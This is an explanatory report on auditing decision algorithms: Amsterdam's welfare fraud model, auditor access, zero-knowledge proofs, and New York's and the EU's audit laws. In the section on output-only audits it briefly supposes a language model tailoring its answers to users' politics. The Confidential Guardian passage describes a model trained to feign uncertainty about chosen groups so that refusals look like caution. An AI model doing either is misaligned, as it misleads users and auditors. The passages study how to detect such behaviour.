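| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions. After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

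The developers did not try to correct other gaps, and some grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

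Still, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

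The reversal may not be firm, because a 22% difference can be small in absolute terms. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, it would have wrongly flagged about 11% of women and 9% of men, and z, the significance measure used earlier for hiring, would be only about 1.3. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of everyone, z would be 2.0, just past the usual cut-off. The pilot didn't show that the model was fair, but the exact size of the gender gap deserves less weight than it has received.

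The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with caseworkers' results on other applications. But the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the project in late November 2023. The register entry is now marked "Out of use", but when last edited in September 2025 it still contained the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do. Those claims date from before the pilot and would mislead anyone who consulted the register to learn how the system performed.

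### What a score of 0.56 meant

More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A score learned from the first group can't keep its meaning in the second. If exactly half of the training cases were positive, the correction for a changed base rate gives

0.56 × (0.07/0.5) / [0.56 × (0.07/0.5) + 0.44 × (0.93/0.5)] = 0.087,

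so an application at the threshold might have had about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. To keep the threshold at a true 56%, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94.

The correction also changes how the threshold weighs needless investigations against missed errors. Flagging above a true 56% makes sense if a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed error, but flagging above 9% makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad, which is the opposite of what the city said it wanted.

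The 9% depends on three assumptions. The first is that the scores are calibrated on the training data, although reweighting can disturb that. The second is that the share of applicants who deserved a flag equals the 7% whom caseworkers flagged. Since more than half of investigations found nothing, the real share could be nearer 3%, which would lower the 9% to about 4%, while errors that caseworkers missed would raise it. The third is that applications with nothing wrong look alike in both populations, which is doubtful because every training case had already led to an investigation. The 9% also applies only to applications exactly at the threshold, and those with higher scores would more often have deserved a flag.

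The 9% figure therefore illustrates how far off the scores could be and is not an estimate of the pilot's success rate. Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the results that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of needless investigations, but would not necessarily have fixed the bias against women and Dutch nationals, which Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain. Anyone who compared the training data with the city's ordinary caseload could have found the mismatch in base rates before the pilot.

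### Auditing data by sending code

Lighthouse Reports asked for the city's documents, code and data in January 2023 and, to its surprise, got most of them at once. Reporters could run the model on invented applicants and see how the score changed, but they could not see how it had scored real people, because European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records.

The reporters instead wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city supplied four-cell tables for eight groupings, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood. The tables covered the training and test data, the 2021–22 applications and the pilot, with results from before and after reweighting. They were enough to calculate every measure above and to discover the effect on parents.

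The arrangement required trust, since the city could have sent back false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. The city's inability to fully reproduce its own work was a bigger problem. It couldn't recreate the split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions stayed the same. Saving the random seed and a checksum for each data file would probably have prevented many of these problems.

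Totals also limit what outsiders can check later. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model corrected for bias against migrants in general could still be unfair to migrant women. Separate tables for gender and citizenship can't show whether it was, so the reporters would have needed the city to run another test.

### What people concluded from it

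Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project, said afterwards that the city had perhaps started with too complicated a system, and that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

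The decision sent applicants back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, one of the model's data scientists, finds this troubling, and the AI ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The question is fair, but it doesn't justify using this model, which in the pilot was biased in much the same direction as the caseworkers and caused more investigations for little gain. Their argument better supports auditing the caseworkers too. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

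Others think the city should never have reached a pilot. Its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded it to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 called for the experiment to stop. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design, which is accurate but incomplete. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, objected that elected members learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and that whether profiling is justified is a political question that no checklist can settle. She and her colleagues also wondered what else the city could have funded with the money,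 which it put at roughly €535,000.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness measures can warn that a whole decision system may be discriminating, but that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Amsterdam satisfied its chosen measure for nationality on old data, but could learn little from this about what would happen to new applicants. Narayanan would rather study the whole bureaucracy, including appeals, staff discretion and the downsides of different thresholds.

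Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to ban the use of risk-profiling algorithms. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports this call and finds very little evidence that such systems work. Amsterdam's model also failed, despite the city's care, but it used a subjective label and a badly placed threshold, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a better model could succeed.

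De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Someone wrongly flagged would then get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit, and auditors would mainly compare how many eligible people the system missed in each group. The city would need a new label, because past investigations contain no record of people who never applied.

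## Who audits, with what access, and what compulsory audits have delivered

Amsterdam's staff, an outside firm and a team of reporters all reviewed the city's welfare model. Each kind of auditor has different access and a different conflict of interest.

A developer's own staff have the best access, since they can use the data, the model and its development records, and they can fix what they find. But their employer decides what to publish and may lose sales if they report that a product doesn't work. Epic's figures for its sepsis model, for example, were much better than those from a hospital that tested it independently.

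A paid auditor can examine only what the contract allows. The client usually chooses the auditor and the scope, and can hire someone else the next year, so an auditor known for giving products failing results could lose business. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, but US law sets rules on their independence and regulators enforce them, while algorithm auditors have few such rules.

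Reporters, academics and campaigners don't depend on the developer for a fee, but they usually see only the system's outputs and often need the company's permission to see more. Newspapers and campaign groups also have an incentive to find bias, because finding it gets them more attention than finding none. If they publish their data and code, others can check whether this incentive skewed the results.

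### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. No one can try every input, so the auditor must guess which ones might cause trouble. Testing can reveal a fault, but clean results can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

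One example is a language model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can only collect answers and look for tailoring, while an auditor with access to the model's internals can check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If no classifier can distinguish conservative from liberal users from the internals, the model is much less likely to be tailoring its answers to their politics.

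Records of how a system was developed can help auditors decide which biases to test for. They may show, for example, that the people who rated the training examples all came from one group.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on outputs, arguing that access to them should be the minimum for any audit because they show how the system behaves and testing them carries less risk than stronger access.

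The two positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on what is being checked. Much of the case for access to internals concerns rare failures and dangerous abilities that someone might deliberately draw out of a language model. For the lender's scoring model, an auditor would probably learn more from past applicants' outcomes and the reasons for choosing the label than from the weights. Internals seem most useful for checking a language model's stated reasons, although the tools for interpreting internals are still unreliable.

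### Secrecy, security and privacy

Developers reply that wider access could expose trade secrets, or let someone steal a model and misuse it. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards against leaks. An auditor could run any analysis through an interface that never releases the weights, or develop tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, the auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities. Contracts can include penalties for leaks, as they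 do in financial auditing. They add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, because even an interface that withholds the weights can reveal enough information to reconstruct them. Someone therefore has to settle disputes over which requests are safe.

Privacy is a separate problem because the records needed to measure bias describe real people. Amsterdam dealt with this by running the reporters' code itself and returning totals, which the reporters had to trust.

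Some developers of language models now give outsiders access to much more than the models' outputs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Readers therefore need to know, at least in general terms, what the company removed, and which questions were outside the scope.

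### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets outsiders check a claim about a model without seeing the model. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the developer can't feasibly find a different model that matches it. The developer then runs the model on test cases and produces a proof that the committed model gave those results. The proof can also cover a claim calculated from the results, such as that two groups' false positive rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

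This would stop a developer from swapping in the answer to a different query. In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, auditors could not detect such swaps from predictions alone.

Researchers have built such proofs for several audit checks. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves that similar applicants, including those who differ in a sensitive detail such as sex, would have received the same decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company calculated a LIME explanation correctly from its committed model. A correctly calculated explanation can still describe the model poorly, because LIME itself may fit badly.

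*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be trained to be unsure about chosen groups of people while staying accurate. A lender could use this to turn away people it doesn't want as customers and present the refusals as caution. The paper's defence compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of reference cases, and uses a proof to guarantee that the confidence figures come from the committed model. If the model is right about 95% of applicants from one district but reports only 60% confidence in those predictions, the gap exposes the manipulation.

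The defence works only if the reference cases include enough of the people affected. If they make up 0.5% of applicants, a random set of 1,000 cases will contain about five of them, too few to reveal much.

The main drawback is computing time, because the developer has to prove every step of the model's arithmetic. For small models, ExpProof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, which anyone could then check in a fraction of a second. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 loan applications would take about ten days on one machine, though newer methods may be faster.

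None of these proofs shows that the test cases resemble real applicants or that their labels are right. The lender could also use a different model for real decisions, unless it supplies a proof with each decision. A proof about cost predictions would not have revealed the health-care algorithm's fault, which was the choice to predict cost.

### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to make employers publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

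The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratio compares selection rates if the tool selects people. If the tool scores them, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the threshold the employer uses.

A ratio based on the median can miss a large gap. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the required ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

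New York City's law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The city's worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit" includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules define the ratio, so the calculation wouldn't change if the federal four-fifths test were abolished.

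The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool predicts job performance, that it gives true reasons or that its confidence is calibrated. The required calculations omit age and disability. Candidates learn which characteristics the tool assesses, but not why it rejected them. They can ask for another selection process, but the employer can refuse.

Several other rules leave employers a lot of room:

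| Subject | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools count | The employer relies only on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions | An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight may be exempt |
| Pooled data | An employer can use an audit of several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool | The results may come mostly from other companies and other kinds of job |
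| Test data | Allowed when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit | The agency has set no standard for test data or for significance |
| Unknown race or sex | The auditor reports the number of people and leaves them out, and may not guess | The ratios may cover only a small share of applicants |
| Small groups | The auditor can leave out the ratio of any group below 2% of the data | Indigenous applicants often disappear from the results |

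The auditor can't have helped to build or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. But the agency keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor can commission the audit of its own product. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $44,000 for the missing audit.

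### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), searched for every audit from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

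Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or thinks its tool is exempt. The title of *Null Compliance* (2024) refers to this problem.

Missing demographic data was the most serious weakness in the audits themselves. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x people are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

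s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

If a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of White applicants, the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.91. If there were another 100 applicants of unknown race, the rate for Black applicants could be between 25% and 75%, and the ratio between 0.45 and 1.36.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being tested. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

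Fewer reports, about 16%, used test data, and some of that data could not show how a tool treats real people. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Most reports used real data, but readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, which all covered tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law allows such pooling, but the pymetrics study found that pooled results can hide gaps at particular employers.

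More than half of the audits (53%) published at least one unfavourable ratio, meaning one below 0.8. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because an audit can include 14 combinations of race and sex, some with very few people, and the ratio for one of them may fall below 0.8 by chance. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four fifths of the White rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

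### How the city enforced the law

The enforcing agency had little capacity to check any of this. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency relied mainly on complaints and received few.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published report 2024-N-6 on the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that enforcement was ineffective. One reason for the lack of complaints was that the city's 311 helpline often didn't pass them to the agency. When the Comptroller's staff called the helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk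 for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The agency had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and where employers had posted the results. The agency had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

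Nobody has confirmed the 17 potential violations. The comparison also can't show how many employers ignore the law, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits.

Timko and Schmidt give the fullest secondary account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting, carried out about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it gains from stricter enforcement. They report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for violations without waiting for complaints, or investigate all 17 potential problems.

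The agency's enforcement became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes its actions up to April against delivery apps, employment agencies and hotel fees, but no case under Local Law 144. By November the agency had more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

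Illinois and Connecticut have chosen other methods. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits. Its courts may consider an employer's own bias tests in a lawsuit, which gives employers a reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

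### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers more of what auditors examine than New York's law does, but it relies less on outside auditors. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI used to choose job applicants, judge whether people are creditworthy or decide who gets public benefits.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers have to look for likely biases and state their assumptions about what the data measures. The developers of the health-care algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of need. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict conditions.

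Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Neither article expressly requires a system to state its confidence in each output.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them, and of the AI system's role in it. Unlike the right in case C-203/22, it covers a refusal that a loan officer bases on the software's recommendation.

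| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | A search for likely biases in the data, with no set measure |
| Design | Nothing | Representative data and appropriate accuracy |
| Reasons | The characteristics that the tool assesses | The main elements of the decision |
| Confidence | Nothing | Overall accuracy, but no confidence figure for each case |
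| Who checks | An independent auditor | Usually the developer |
| What the public sees | A summary of the ratios | An entry in a public register for most systems, without test results |

Developers of AI systems for hiring, credit and benefits assess their own systems and declare them compliant. National authorities can demand documents and data, and can get the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Whether this works will depend on the authorities having the expertise and staff that New York's agency lacked.

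The duties in Articles 10, 13 and 15 were due to apply from August 2026. That year the EU amended the law to postpone them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. So there are no results yet to compare with New York's.

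### The charge of false assurance

Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it can lead the public and regulators to trust a system that nobody has examined properly. Gerchick and colleagues found examples of poor audits in New York. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

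One argument for weak audits is that they still produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Without Local Law 144, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no published ratios to analyse, and the Comptroller's staff would have had no audits to check against the rules. The requirements are also minimums that legislators can raise. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, permanent copies of old audits, version numbers for tools and tests on more groups. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods.

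This defence works for audits that publish their numbers. Anyone can use the selection rates and the number of unknown applicants to calculate how much those applicants could change the result, but no one can do that with a green mark or the word "passed". The defence also assumes that someone does the checking, and most job applicants will see only the employer's claim. In New York, the checking took a research team hundreds of hours and a state audit that came two and a half years after enforcement began.
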